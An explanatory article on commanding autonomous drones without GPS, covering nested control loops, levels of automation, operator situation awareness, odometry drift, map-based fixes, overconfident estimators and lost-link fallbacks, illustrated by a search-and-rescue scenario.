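# From pilot to mission commander: operating autonomous drones without GPS

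## What does it mean to command a drone instead of flying it?

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. For years, the person in charge of it on the ground flew it by hand, watching the aircraft or its video feed and moving two sticks. Software now does much of this work, and the person increasingly gives the drone a goal, sets limits, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. Someone who does this for one or more drones without steering them is a mission commander. The title has no legal force, but civil aviation rules may still hold that person responsible as the remote pilot in command.

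Search and rescue is a good example. A hiker has failed to return from a wooded valley, and one operator stands at the trailhead with four quadcopters, each carrying a daylight camera and a thermal one. Under the trees, the drones receive no usable signal from GPS (shorthand, here and below, for all satellite positioning systems). Halfway up the valley, a ridge blocks the line of sight, and the radio link fades behind it. The operator cannot fly four drones manually at once, and would struggle to fly even one between tree trunks using a video feed that keeps breaking up. She has to automate much of the flying, and it matters a great deal which parts she automates.

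### The loops inside a drone

A multicopter stays in the air because software corrects it hundreds of times a second. Each correction comes from a control loop, which measures something, compares it with a wanted value and acts to shrink the difference. The loops are nested, and the output of each becomes the wanted value for the next one in. *Controller Diagrams*, part of the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, shows the chain for a multicopter. The position controller commands a velocity. The velocity controller commands an acceleration, which software converts into a thrust and a tilt. The attitude controller calculates how fast the aircraft must rotate to reach that tilt, and the innermost controller drives the motors to produce the rotation.

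The position controller is little more than one multiplication:

commanded velocity = gain × (target position − estimated position)

With a gain of 1 per second, a drone three metres short of its target gets a command to fly towards it at three metres per second, and the commanded speed falls as the gap closes. The formula uses an estimated position because the drone has only an estimate of where it is. If that estimate is five metres out, the loop will hold the aircraft steadily five metres from where it should be and register no error.

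Inner loops have to run faster than outer ones. In ArduCopter, the multicopter version of the ArduPilot autopilot, the position loop runs 50 times a second, the velocity loop 100 times and the two rotation loops 400 times, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). For other systems, *Obstacle avoidance-driven controller for safety-critical aerial robots* (2020) gives about 10 times a second as a typical lower figure for position, and 250 to 500 for attitude.

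How quickly an aircraft responds is different from how often its control loops compute. For one real rotorcraft, *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) gives bandwidths of about 40 radians per second for body rotation, 5 to 10 for attitude and 1 to 2 for movement through space. Inverting these gives rough response times of 0.025 seconds, 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and 0.5 to 1 second. A person takes about 0.25 seconds to react to what she sees, before any radio delay, which is too slow to balance a quadcopter's motors by hand.

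Slower loops sit above the position loop, though designers divide them in different ways. A path loop connects positions into a route around obstacles. A task loop chooses what to do next, such as which strip of forest to cover or whether to circle back over a warm spot. The mission loop covers what the flight is for and when it should end. Robot designers often have each level plan about ten times as far ahead as the one beneath it, and the approximate time scales below roughly follow that pattern.

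| Loop | What it settles | Rough time scale | By stick | By waypoint | By objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and attitude | Tilt and rotation | Hundredths to tenths of a second | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Velocity | Speed and direction | About a second | Drone, on the pilot's command | Drone | Drone |
| Path | Where to fly, and around what | Seconds to tens of seconds | Person | Drone, along points the person chose | Drone |
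| Task | What to do next, and where | Minutes | Person | Person | Drone, within limits |
| Mission | Purpose, limits, when to stop | Tens of minutes to hours | Person | Person | Person |

Even stick flying involves a good deal of automation. In a common assisted mode, the stick sets the drone's velocity and the pilot judges its position by eye. Software holds the position only when she lets go of the stick and the drone has to hover. Racing pilots switch off more of the automation and command rotation directly, so they have to control the drone's orientation themselves. With waypoints, the pilot picks points on a map and decides what to do at each, and the drone flies between them. With an objective, she might order the drone to search the east slope below the cliff, fly no lower than 20 metres and return with a quarter of its battery left. Software divides up the slope, plans the routes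 and changes them during the flight.

The main argument for moving the person to the outer loops is that it frees their attention. Mary Cummings and colleagues at MIT make this argument in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), which groups the loops into motion control, navigation, and management of the mission and its sensors. Another loop, for monitoring the health of the aircraft, runs alongside these, and a busy operator checks it only now and then. If motion control fails, navigation and the mission fail too, so someone who flies by hand must put motion control first and has little attention left for the other loops. Cummings and colleagues trace numerous crashes of the Predator, a large American military drone, to operators who had too much to attend to or attended to the wrong loop. Automating the inner loops removes the burden of flying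 by hand, though the mission still fails if those loops fail.

### Supervisory control, and how much of what to automate

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan of MIT, who did much to define the term, used it in its strict sense to mean that one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through the machine. The idea owes a lot to underwater work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, where murky water, noise and time delays make direct control clumsy. Running the fast control loop at the vehicle's end of the connection avoids much of this difficulty. A delay then slows the operator's ability to assign and check jobs, but it no longer makes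 the machine unstable. The operator in the valley has the same problem, with trees and rock in place of water.

A person and a computer can share control or trade it. They share control when both work on the same task at once, as when the operator steers a drone slightly sideways while software holds its height and avoids branches. They trade control when one hands the whole task to the other, and the takeover can be awkward. With undersea manipulators in the late 1970s, the remote arm moved under computer control, so its position no longer matched that of the control arm in the operator's hand. Similarly, a commander who takes over a drone she has not watched for five minutes may not know which way it is facing.

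Sheridan and Verplank's best-known contribution is a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options, then narrows the list, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is also called management by consent. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before going ahead, which is one form of management by exception. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without taking the person into account.

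The scale works well for a single decision and badly for a whole aircraft, since a drone may do one thing at level 10 and another at level 2. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four:

- acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data;
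- analysing it, which means drawing inferences from the data;
- deciding, which means selecting among possible actions;
- acting, which means carrying out the choice.

Each function can have its own level of automation. One of the valley drones might automatically point its thermal camera and mark warm shapes that look like a person, so the first two functions run at a high level. It might then need the operator's approval to leave the search pattern and descend for a closer look, but carry out the descent automatically. Another team might let the drone descend without approval but keep a person looking at the raw thermal picture, because the team distrusts the software that labels the shapes. Both teams could accurately describe their drones as semi-autonomous. The levels can also change during a flight, according to PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers that uses the same four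 functions.

Public debate tends to use a shorter set of terms. A person is *in* the loop when the machine waits for her before it acts, *on* the loop when it acts unless she stops it, and *out of* the loop when it acts and she cannot intervene. In *Computing on the Fly*, the report of a workshop on civilian drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) expect operators to move from in the loop to on the loop. They picture one operator overseeing fifty delivery drones and intervening only when a drone meets a situation it has not been verified to handle. The number fifty is illustrative and does not come from a trial.

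These phrases hide most of what matters when they are applied to a whole drone, because the operator's role can differ from task to task. The valley operator may at the same time be out of the loop for motor control, on the loop for the route, and in the loop for the decision to send a ground team to a warm shape. Human factors researchers also use "out of the loop" in a different sense, for a person who has every right to intervene but has lost track of events. The label can also change while the software stays the same. Once a drone passes behind the ridge, the operator's objections can't reach it, so the right to object has no effect, and a drone that needs approval will keep waiting.

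During the Iraq war, the crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries were on the loop, with about 15 seconds to veto an engagement that the computer had selected. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues recount that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that the operators admitted they lacked training in a very complex system. The crews had the formal power to stop an engagement, but much of the trouble lay earlier, in the information and analysis they needed to decide whether to use it, which the term "on the loop" does not describe.

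### What the commander has to know, and how researchers measure it

An operator who no longer steers still has to understand what is happening. This is usually called situation awareness. The standard definition, from the American human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. In the valley, the operator perceives that drone 3 has 40 per cent of its battery and a weakening link. She comprehends that the remaining charge will not cover the rest of its strip and the climb back over the ridge. She projects that in about six minutes the drone will turn for home and leave the lower gully unsearched, and she does so early enough to send another drone.

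Screens can easily provide the first level of awareness, but the other two are much harder to provide. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018), the Army researcher Grant Taylor described operators of several drones as "drowning in data, starved for information". Mark Draper of the Air Force Research Laboratory told the same meeting that his field had started with the operators of a single drone and moved on to one operator with several, and he named workload and managing attention as major challenges. How awareness decays is discussed with the evidence on monitoring, but two measures come up so often in that evidence that they need explaining first.

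Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The participant then answers questions from memory, such as where drone 2 is, which drone will run short of battery first, and whether any two drones will cross paths in the next minute. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record, and the simulation resumes. SAGAT partly addresses an old complaint about the concept of situation awareness, that people infer lost awareness from a bad outcome and then use it to explain that outcome, because it tests what the person knew before anything went wrong. However, a real flight cannot be frozen, the questions favour what a person remembers over what she knows where to look up, and researchers still dispute how well awareness scores predict performance.

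NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, measures workload by asking people about it. After a task the participant rates six things on scales that run from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, her own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure of 1988 she also goes through the fifteen possible pairs of these and says which of the two contributed more to the workload. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is

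score = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) ÷ 15

Many experimenters skip the weights and average the ratings. With or without weights, the score is a personal judgement made afterwards. It is fairly good for comparing two interfaces used by the same people, but much less useful for comparing two experiments with different people and tasks. A lower score is not always better, because people with almost nothing to do watch badly, and a supervisor can report a low workload after missing something important.

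### Losing the satellites and losing the operator

In the valley, the drones lose both satellite positioning and the link to their operator. These are separate systems, since a GPS receiver only receives satellite signals and the operator's link is a two-way radio. Flight is *GPS-denied* when satellite positioning is unusable because trees or rock block the signals, a jammer drowns them in noise, or a spoofer sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Flight is *communications-denied* when the operator's link has failed. A hostile force may well attack both systems, and in a gorge the same rock may block both, but either can fail alone.

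The four drones, each in a different place, show the difference between lacking a satellite position and lacking a link to the operator. Drone 1 is over the meadow by the trailhead and has both. Drone 2 is under the trees on the near slope, with a link but no satellite position. Drone 3 is above open scree behind the ridge, with a satellite position but no link. Drone 4 is in the wooded gully beyond and has neither.

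Without GPS, Drone 2 stays level but drifts. *Obstacle avoidance-driven controller for safety-critical aerial robots* explains that the attitude controller can keep an aircraft stable with no input from the position controller, but the error in position persists and may grow. The operator can still see the drone's video and could fly it by hand, but she would be neglecting the other three. She can't send it to a waypoint either, because it doesn't know where it is. Unless the drone can work out its motion from its own sensors, losing GPS forces the operator back into the inner control loops.

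Drone 3's inner loops all work, so it can fly to any point already in its plan. But it has lost the operator, who closes the task and mission loops by judging what to do next. If the thermal camera picks up a warm shape on the scree, nobody on the ground will know until the link returns. Drone 4 needs on-board substitutes for the satellites and the operator at the same time, so it has to make decisions that no person can check, based partly on an uncertain position.

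Engineers have long known about both problems. Albus (1997), in *4-D/RCS*, a design document for American military ground vehicles, noted that foliage can block GPS and jammers can defeat it, and that radio beyond line of sight would usually carry 20 kilobytes per second or less, perhaps intermittently. The document called for controllers that accept mission-level commands and carry them out with or without contact with a supervisor, who might oversee up to six vehicles. Vehicles of the time were far from meeting this requirement, and progress since then has been uneven. Butler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that robotics algorithms still assume perfect communication, that false location signals break applications that depend on covering an area, and that lost links cascade into system failures.

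Losing GPS and losing the radio link both mean that the drone has to do more on board. A drone without GPS could in principle send its video to a computer on the ground and get its position back, but the velocity loop would then depend on a radio link and its delays, and in the gully there is no link, so the drone has to estimate its position itself. A drone without a link also has to carry its instructions, including what it may do when they don't fit what it finds.

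The cost of crews is another reason to move from flying drones to commanding them, and it was one before jamming became a common worry. Cummings and colleagues noted in 2007 that the Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two, and that the American military wanted one person to handle several aircraft instead. That is possible only if the aircraft fly and navigate by themselves, and it takes experiments to find out how many one person can then supervise. Civilian operators also want fewer people per aircraft. Butler and colleagues describe a progression from one pilot per drone, to one operator for many, to a pool of operators and software agents that jointly manage a fleet.

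The two pressures differ in whether operators can rely on the network. A delivery company that saves on pilots still expects its few operators to see every aircraft, so it can automate the flying and leave the exceptions to them. Butler and colleagues tie the success of their shared fleets to robust communications. The valley operator cannot count on staying connected to drones 3 and 4 once they cross the ridge. Before they cross, she has to make the decisions she would otherwise have made while watching them, or leave those decisions to the aircraft.

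## How does a drone find its way without GPS, and what can it get wrong?

A drone without GPS can work out its position in two ways. It can start from a known point and add up its own movements, which is called odometry. It can also get its position directly, called a fix, by comparing what it senses with something already on record, such as a building on a map or a radio beacon at a surveyed spot. Odometry works in most places and updates the position many times a second, but every small mistake stays in the sum, so the error grows during the flight, which is called drift. The error of a fix doesn't grow this way because each fix is independent of earlier ones. But fixes need a map or a beacon, and if the drone matches its view to the wrong building, its estimated position can suddenly be wrong by hundreds of metres. Drones that fly far without GPS usually combine odometry with fixes.

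### Adding up movements

The basic sensor is the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that measures acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second or more. Software adds up the rotation to find which way the drone is pointing, and uses the answer to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration. It adds up what is left to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. Acceleration therefore goes through two sums, and a small constant error in it, called a bias, grows with the square of time:

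position error = ½ × bias × time²

Suppose an accelerometer has a bias of 0.02 metres per second squared, an illustrative figure equal to about a five-hundredth of gravity. The estimated position will be off by 1 metre after ten seconds, 36 metres after a minute and 900 metres after five minutes. Misjudging the drone's tilt by just over a tenth of a degree has the same effect, because some of gravity is then mistaken for sideways acceleration. A cheap IMU can therefore guide a drone without other sensors for a few seconds, but not for the length of a search.

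Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) adds a camera to the IMU. Software picks out distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a rock, follows them from frame to frame and calculates the camera's movement from how they shift. A single camera cannot determine the scale of that movement, because a short movement past nearby objects looks the same as a long movement past distant ones. The IMU supplies the scale, and the camera images allow the software to estimate the IMU's bias and subtract it. The position error then grows roughly with distance flown, far more slowly than with the IMU alone. Gravity keeps the tilt estimate from drifting, but neither sensor can measure direction relative to north, so the heading drifts. A heading error of one degree puts the drone 17 metres to one side after a kilometre. A compass helps, except near steel and reinforced concrete.

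Ordinary cameras work poorly in darkness and smoke. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (Stone, Petersen and Peterson, 2026) describes a quadcopter that uses a thermal camera instead, along with a laser range finder, a barometer and a magnetometer. It flew a 3.1-kilometre box pattern at 30 metres per second, steering by its own position estimate. At the end, that estimate was 31.5 metres from the GPS position, a drift of 1.0 per cent of the distance flown. This was a single flight, and the box pattern makes the drift look smaller because a scale error on one side largely cancels on the opposite side.

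The figure also depends on details that have little to do with cameras. When Stone and colleagues replayed the log of a 4-kilometre flight with many sharp turns, the final error was 150 metres without their filter for airframe vibration and 31 metres with it. Fast air over the barometer produced height errors of more than 15 metres, and correcting for this cut the average drift over five flights from 3.2 to 1.3 per cent. Thermal images have little contrast in snow, in rain or over recently wet ground, and the camera stops giving valid images for a quarter of a second to a second while it recalibrates. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 7.5 to 30 metres in that time.

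A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Software shifts each new scan until its surfaces line up with those in earlier scans, and uses that shift to calculate how the drone has moved. If the software also joins the scans into a map and locates the drone within it, the process is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which can also use cameras. SLAM is especially useful when the drone returns to a place it has already mapped. The software recognises the place, measures how far its position estimate has drifted and corrects the whole path, which is called loop closure. A drone flying up a new gully can't make this correction until it comes back. Even then, the map only gives its position relative to the take-off point, so someone still has to supply that point's coordinates.

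Radar can replace the camera in thick smoke or dust. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), a study of radar on small drones, reports an indoor flight of 116 metres in which position and heading both drifted, because neither a radar nor an IMU can measure absolute position or heading. The drift resembled a random walk, so the error at the end of one flight is only one of many possible values, and the same is true of the 31.5 metres.

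All these systems use sensors that their builders chose. In *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs*, Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke (2025) instead wanted to fly without GPS on unmodified consumer drones that rescue services can buy, such as the DJI Mini 3 Pro. The manufacturer's software does not give other programs the raw inertial data. It supplies speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second and orientation in steps of 0.1 degrees, and only when a value changes. An uncorrected speed error of 0.1 metres per second adds 6 metres of position error a minute, so the team could not calculate position from the speeds alone. They adapted an existing VIO program to assume constant velocity between camera images and to correct its estimates with the coarse speed and orientation readings.

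The drone flew to five targets in each of five runs, and its average distance from a target was 4.7 centimetres. But the team measured that distance with the same odometry that steered the drone, so a metre of drift would not have changed the figure. A better test compared an outdoor map built from the drone's images with a lidar reference map. Excluding points more than a metre from the reference map, the average discrepancy was 13.5 centimetres using positions from odometry and 15 centimetres using positions from GPS. This supports the system's accuracy over a small site, but Schleich and colleagues give no figure for drift over a long flight.

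The system's odometry also runs on the remote control, using video that the drone sends down. On average, the drone began to move 496 milliseconds after the ground station sent a command, and the movement showed up there after 839 milliseconds. Running the odometry on the remote control means the drone doesn't have to carry a computer, which is sensible in a collapsed hall with the crew at the door. Behind the ridge in the valley, the drone would lose its link and, with it, its position estimate.

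### Five minutes to the boundary

An example with invented numbers shows how drift limits a flight. Drone 2, under the trees, starts with a correct estimate of its position and flies at 10 metres per second. The estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown. The operator has set the edge of the drone's search area 30 metres short of a power line.

time until the margin is used up = margin ÷ (drift × speed) = 30 ÷ (0.01 × 10) = 300 seconds

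After five minutes the drone has flown 3 kilometres and may be 30 metres from where its icon appears. The icon can be on the edge of the search area while the drone is at the power line. By then the drone needs to correct its position estimate, using either a map or help from the operator, who might recognise a bend in the stream on the video and mark it on her screen.

Small changes to the assumptions can greatly change how long the margin lasts. If the starting fix is 10 metres out and the drift is in the same direction, the margin lasts 200 seconds. At a drift of 3.2 per cent, it lasts about a minute and a half. Halving the speed doubles the time, but the drone covers no more ground. A drift rate is also an average over whole flights, so half the flights or more could exceed it at some point. The percentage is meaningless for a hovering drone, because its position estimate can still drift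 while the distance flown is zero.

### Getting a fix

Most research on map fixes uses satellite photographs with known coordinates. *SWA-PF* (2025) describes two common ways of comparing them with the drone's camera image. In template matching, software compares the image with one part of the photograph after another, scoring the similarity pixel by pixel. In feature matching, it finds distinctive points in both pictures, gives each a numerical description, pairs those that agree and uses the pairs to work out where the camera was. Both methods have to cope with the same hillside looking quite different at another height, in another season or on an old map. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) instead matches the shapes of buildings to maps of their footprints, which avoids the problem of seasonal colour changes but is of little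 use in places without buildings, such as forests.

Terrain matching depends heavily on height above the ground. Stone and colleagues cite a suborbital rocket flight in which matching images from a downward camera to satellite maps gave an average error below 55 metres while the rocket travelled at more than 240 metres per second. They rule out terrain matching for their own fast, low flights because the camera sees too little ground at once.

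A contest at the Erding airbase in Bavaria tested this problem at walking pace. The organiser, the German innovation agency SPRIN-D, asked teams to fly a drone 9 kilometres past a series of flags, below 25 metres and without satellite positioning. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning drone, which matched heights instead of photographs. Before the flight, the team turned public survey data into a map of heights above the ground, in one-metre cells. In the air, a lidar built a similar map of the drone's surroundings, 30 to 60 metres across, and the software used a compass to align that map with north. It reduced both maps to edges where the height jumped by more than 5 metres, which kept buildings and trees and dropped cars and fences. It then slid the small map over the large one and scored the match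 at each position.

Relying on the best map score alone would be risky, because one row of trees looks much like another. The software therefore used a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses at the drone's position. It moved each guess according to the odometry and weighted it by the map score at its new place. After every 10 metres of flight, the software drew a new set of guesses from the old one in proportion to their weights, so poor guesses disappeared and good ones multiplied. It reported the centre of the largest cluster as the drone's position.

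The table gives the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, for the two earlier test flights and six contest flights.

| Terrain | Distance flown | Error, odometry with compass | Error after map matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and open field (test) | 830 m | 8 m | 5 m |
| Forest and open field (test) | 495 m | 36 m | 13 m |
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
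| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |

Map matching helped most when odometry had gone badly wrong. In the last two flights it made the error slightly worse, but those differences are too small to mean much, because the true path in the contest was known only roughly. Werner and colleagues had GPS for the test flights, but they reconstructed the contest paths by hand from footage of recognisable places, to within an estimated 5 metres. In the second test, they deliberately gave the drone a starting position about 32 metres off, and map matching reduced the error to about 4 metres once trees came into view. They argue that on a long mission, recovering from such an error matters more than keeping the error low throughout.

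Flying autonomously without GPS was still hard in 2025. Only three of the nine teams in the contest flew more than 100 metres autonomously. Some teams had relied on satellite photographs and found them highly unreliable at that height. The winner averaged 1.2 to 1.7 metres per second, and its longer flights ended well short of 9 kilometres because of flat batteries and hardware faults.

Radio beacons avoid the problem of lookalike trees, because each beacon identifies itself. The drone sends a pulse, the beacon replies after a known delay, and the time taken gives the distance:

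distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − reply delay) ÷ 2

One distance places the drone somewhere on a sphere around the beacon. If a barometer supplies the height, a second beacon normally narrows this to two points and a third picks one of them. The result doesn't drift, and it is an absolute position if somebody has surveyed the beacons. Accuracy depends on precise timing, because radio signals travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. It also depends on where the beacons stand. Three beacons close together at the trailhead would measure distance up the valley well and position across it poorly. A signal that bounces off a cliff takes a longer path and makes the beacon seem further away. A ridge can also block the radio signal, and a jammer can drown it out.

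Some tasks, such as landing on a ship, require a drone to know its position relative to an object but not its map coordinates. On 14 October 2026 the US Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or pilot control. According to the Navy's release, published in Seapower Magazine as *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the drone used its own cameras and motion sensors, while software recognised the ship's shape, guided the approach and predicted the rise and fall of the deck. The usual alternative is a radar system that costs millions of dollars and includes shipboard equipment that can take months to install.

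The Vanguard USA, a news site, pointed out that the Navy did not name the aircraft or the ship or give the date of the test. The Navy's release also omits the number of attempts, the success rate, the state of the sea and the distance flown. Engineers had first tested the software indoors over a scale model of a patrol craft. The Navy describes the flights as initial demonstrations and the software as ready for operational testing. The announcement is therefore good evidence that such a landing has happened, but it does not show how often it works or how the drone would find a ship that is out of sight, which is the part of the task where drift matters.

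### How the estimates combine

The program that merges all these measurements is the state estimator. Many estimators are variants of the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It predicts the new position from the drone's motion and increases the stated uncertainty. When a measurement arrives, it moves the prediction towards the measurement and reduces the uncertainty. The size of the move depends on this weight:

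weight of the fix = (uncertainty of prediction)² ÷ [(uncertainty of prediction)² + (uncertainty of fix)²]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that odometry puts a drone 3,000 metres up the valley with an uncertainty of 30 metres, so the true position should lie within 30 metres of that estimate about two times in three. A map match puts it at 2,960 metres, with an uncertainty of 10. The map match gets a weight of 30² ÷ (30² + 10²), or 0.9, so the new estimate is 2,964 metres, and its uncertainty falls to about 9.5. Most estimators also check whether a measurement is plausible before using it. Here the two positions differ by 40 metres, about 1.3 times their combined uncertainty of 32 metres, so the match passes.

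If the odometry is just as wrong but reports an uncertainty of 1 metre, the combined uncertainty is about 10 metres. A difference of 40 metres then looks like a gross error, so the estimator rejects the correct fix. Even without that check, the fix would have a weight of only 0.01 and would move the estimate by 40 centimetres. An understated uncertainty therefore puts a misleading number on the screen and also stops the drone from correcting its position estimate.

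### Confident errors

Estimators sometimes underestimate the uncertainty of their own results, and engineers call such estimators *inconsistent* (*A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework*, 2025). One cause is that the filter approximates curved relationships with straight lines around its current estimate. As the estimate changes, the simplified equations can appear to contain information about heading that no sensor measured.

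Surfaces without features are a more ordinary cause of error. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted a drone's VIO by flying it fast enough to blur the images and by approaching blank surfaces. If an estimator reports its uncertainty accurately, its error should almost never exceed three times that uncertainty. The error exceeded this limit in two of the three directions, at about one minute and again at two, as the estimate first drifted and then diverged. The software had resolved the conflict between the camera and the IMU by changing its estimate of the IMU's bias, so the measurements seemed to agree even though the position was wrong.

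The most extreme figures come from ground vehicles. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, tested four lidar-inertial estimators on 67 recorded routes. The reported variances (squared uncertainties) were a hundred to ten million times too small, so the stated error margins were between ten and about 3,000 times too small. In an urban tunnel, where the walls look the same along the whole length, one estimator reported an uncertainty of centimetres when its error was kilometres. The reported uncertainty depended mainly on software settings and hardly at all on the surroundings. Drones move differently from cars, but many use the same kind of estimator, and a long corridor or a uniform gorge poses the same problem as the tunnel.

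Darkness and thick smoke are often easier to detect, because the camera loses the points it was following. *Adaptive Covariance and Quaternion-Focused Hybrid Error-State EKF/UKF for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2025) reduces the weight of suspect images almost to zero when this happens. The drone then relies on its IMU, and the error again grows with the square of time. Partial darkness and drifting smoke can be worse. If most of the points the software follows are on something moving, it may treat that movement as the drone's own. Lanegger and colleagues compare this to sitting in a stationary train while the next one pulls out.

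A false map match produces a sudden error instead of a gradual one. Werner and colleagues often saw their position guesses split into several clusters because different places looked alike. Picking the largest cluster usually worked, but an operator who sees only a single point on the map can't tell that there were other candidates. *SASGeo* (2026) proposes that a drone should withhold an ambiguous fix and continue with odometry until the evidence improves. So far, only synthetic data supports this idea, and it has not been tested in flight. Some published accuracy figures also leave out the worst matches. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts any error above 50 metres as drift and calculates its average error from the rest of the flight. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms if the success rate is reported alongside it, but the excluded errors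 are the ones that matter most to an operator.

A spoofed GPS signal also produces a false fix. The receiver reports a position with a small uncertainty, so the estimator gives it a large weight. The plausibility check catches a position that disagrees sharply with the odometry, but it can pass one that stays close to the estimator's prediction. The check accepts larger disagreements as the drone's uncertainty grows, so a drone that has flown a long time without a fix is more likely to accept a false one, whether it comes from a spoofer or from mistaking one row of trees for another.

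Engineers have partial remedies. Lanegger and colleagues built an alarm that detects the high-frequency jitter that tends to appear in a failing estimator's velocity. In 23 minutes of outdoor flight data, it caught only 51 to 58 per cent of the failures, depending on the sensors, and 60 to 84 per cent of its alarms were correct. Rønning and colleagues suggest running two estimators side by side. If they disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one is overconfident. Agreement proves little, because both may make the same mistake. In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) had drones drop markers or mark walls where the surroundings offered too few features. This reduced the position error by about 35 per cent in corridor tests with five runs per set-up.

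### What the operator can read from the icon

The operator's map shows each of the four valley drones as a sharp icon, but each icon's position is an estimate. Drone 1 has GPS and is probably within a few metres of its icon. Drone 2's icon looks the same whether the drone had a good map match ten seconds ago or has flown on odometry for four minutes and is close to using up its margin.

The operator needs the estimator's uncertainty, but she can't rely on it alone, given the evidence that it can be overconfident. The time since the last fix is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the estimator judging its own accuracy correctly. She can combine that time with the speed and a cautious drift rate to estimate how far the position has drifted, as in the five-minute example. She also needs to know which source is in use, because odometry error tends to grow slowly, while map matching can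 suddenly place the aircraft somewhere that looks similar. When the system switches from one source to the other, the aircraft's icon may jump across the screen even though the aircraft is flying straight.

She can sometimes do better than the software. *SatFix* (2026) locates a drone from one slanted photograph and a satellite map, starting from the observation that a skilled operator can do the same by eye. She can do this for Drone 2 while its video lasts. Before Drone 4 leaves, she has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable and what it may do when it is lost.

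The error also affects every location the drone reports. If Drone 2 marks a warm shape while its position estimate is 30 metres off, the coordinates the ground team receives will be off by about the same amount, which in thick forest can mean walking past the hiker. A strip of hillside that the map shows as searched may also have a gap along one edge. Before the operator crosses that strip off, she has to consider how reliable the drone's position estimate was while it flew there.

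## Who decides what when the radio link fades?

Before Drones 3 and 4 cross the ridge and lose contact, the valley operator has to settle which kinds of decisions the drones may make themselves. She can allow each kind, allow it under conditions, or forbid it. Where she sets no rule, the manufacturer's settings apply.

### What the operator can settle before the link goes

The broadest instruction is an objective with priorities. If the operator orders a drone to search the stream bed first and the east slope second, its software can work out what to drop when the battery runs low, which it couldn't do from a list of waypoints alone.

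She sets a safety envelope around the objective, with fixed limits such as a boundary, a minimum height and a battery reserve, which no plan may override. A drone whose position estimate may have drifted by 30 metres should stay 30 metres further inside the boundary than one with a fresh fix. The battery reserve needs no allowance for drift, because the drone measures its charge directly.

Permissions are narrower, and they should expire. The operator might allow Drone 2 to drop to 10 metres over one warm shape until 14:20. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a design for mixed teams of air and ground robots, ties a person's authorisation to one threat and requires it before the software releases a mission. In the valley, a similar rule would stop approval for one warm shape from carrying over to the next. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company paper based on simulated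 aircraft, adds limits on time and place. Its planner issues each aircraft a numbered contract with corridors, speed limits and arrival times that the aircraft's controller can follow. Separate rules force a defined fallback when no permitted option remains.

For some decisions, the operator will want the drone to request approval first, so she must also decide what it does if no answer arrives. If the drone may act unless she objects in time, the countdown should start only when her station confirms that it has received the request. Without that confirmation, the drone could save the picture, skip the action and continue with something it already has permission to do.

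The last thing to settle is what the drone does when the link fails altogether.

### Return, hold, land or continue

Most radio gaps are short, so designers usually make a drone wait before it does anything drastic. In *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, the drone treats the link as lost after three seconds without a heartbeat, a short message that shows the connection is alive. It then flies to a rally point and circles there while it tries to get five unbroken seconds of contact. If it can't, it returns to its launch point. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) bases the drone's response on what still works. The drone hovers if the outage is temporary, returns to base if communication is permanently lost, and makes an emergency landing if it has also lost its position. If it can neither fly on nor land safely, it stops its engines and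 opens a parachute.

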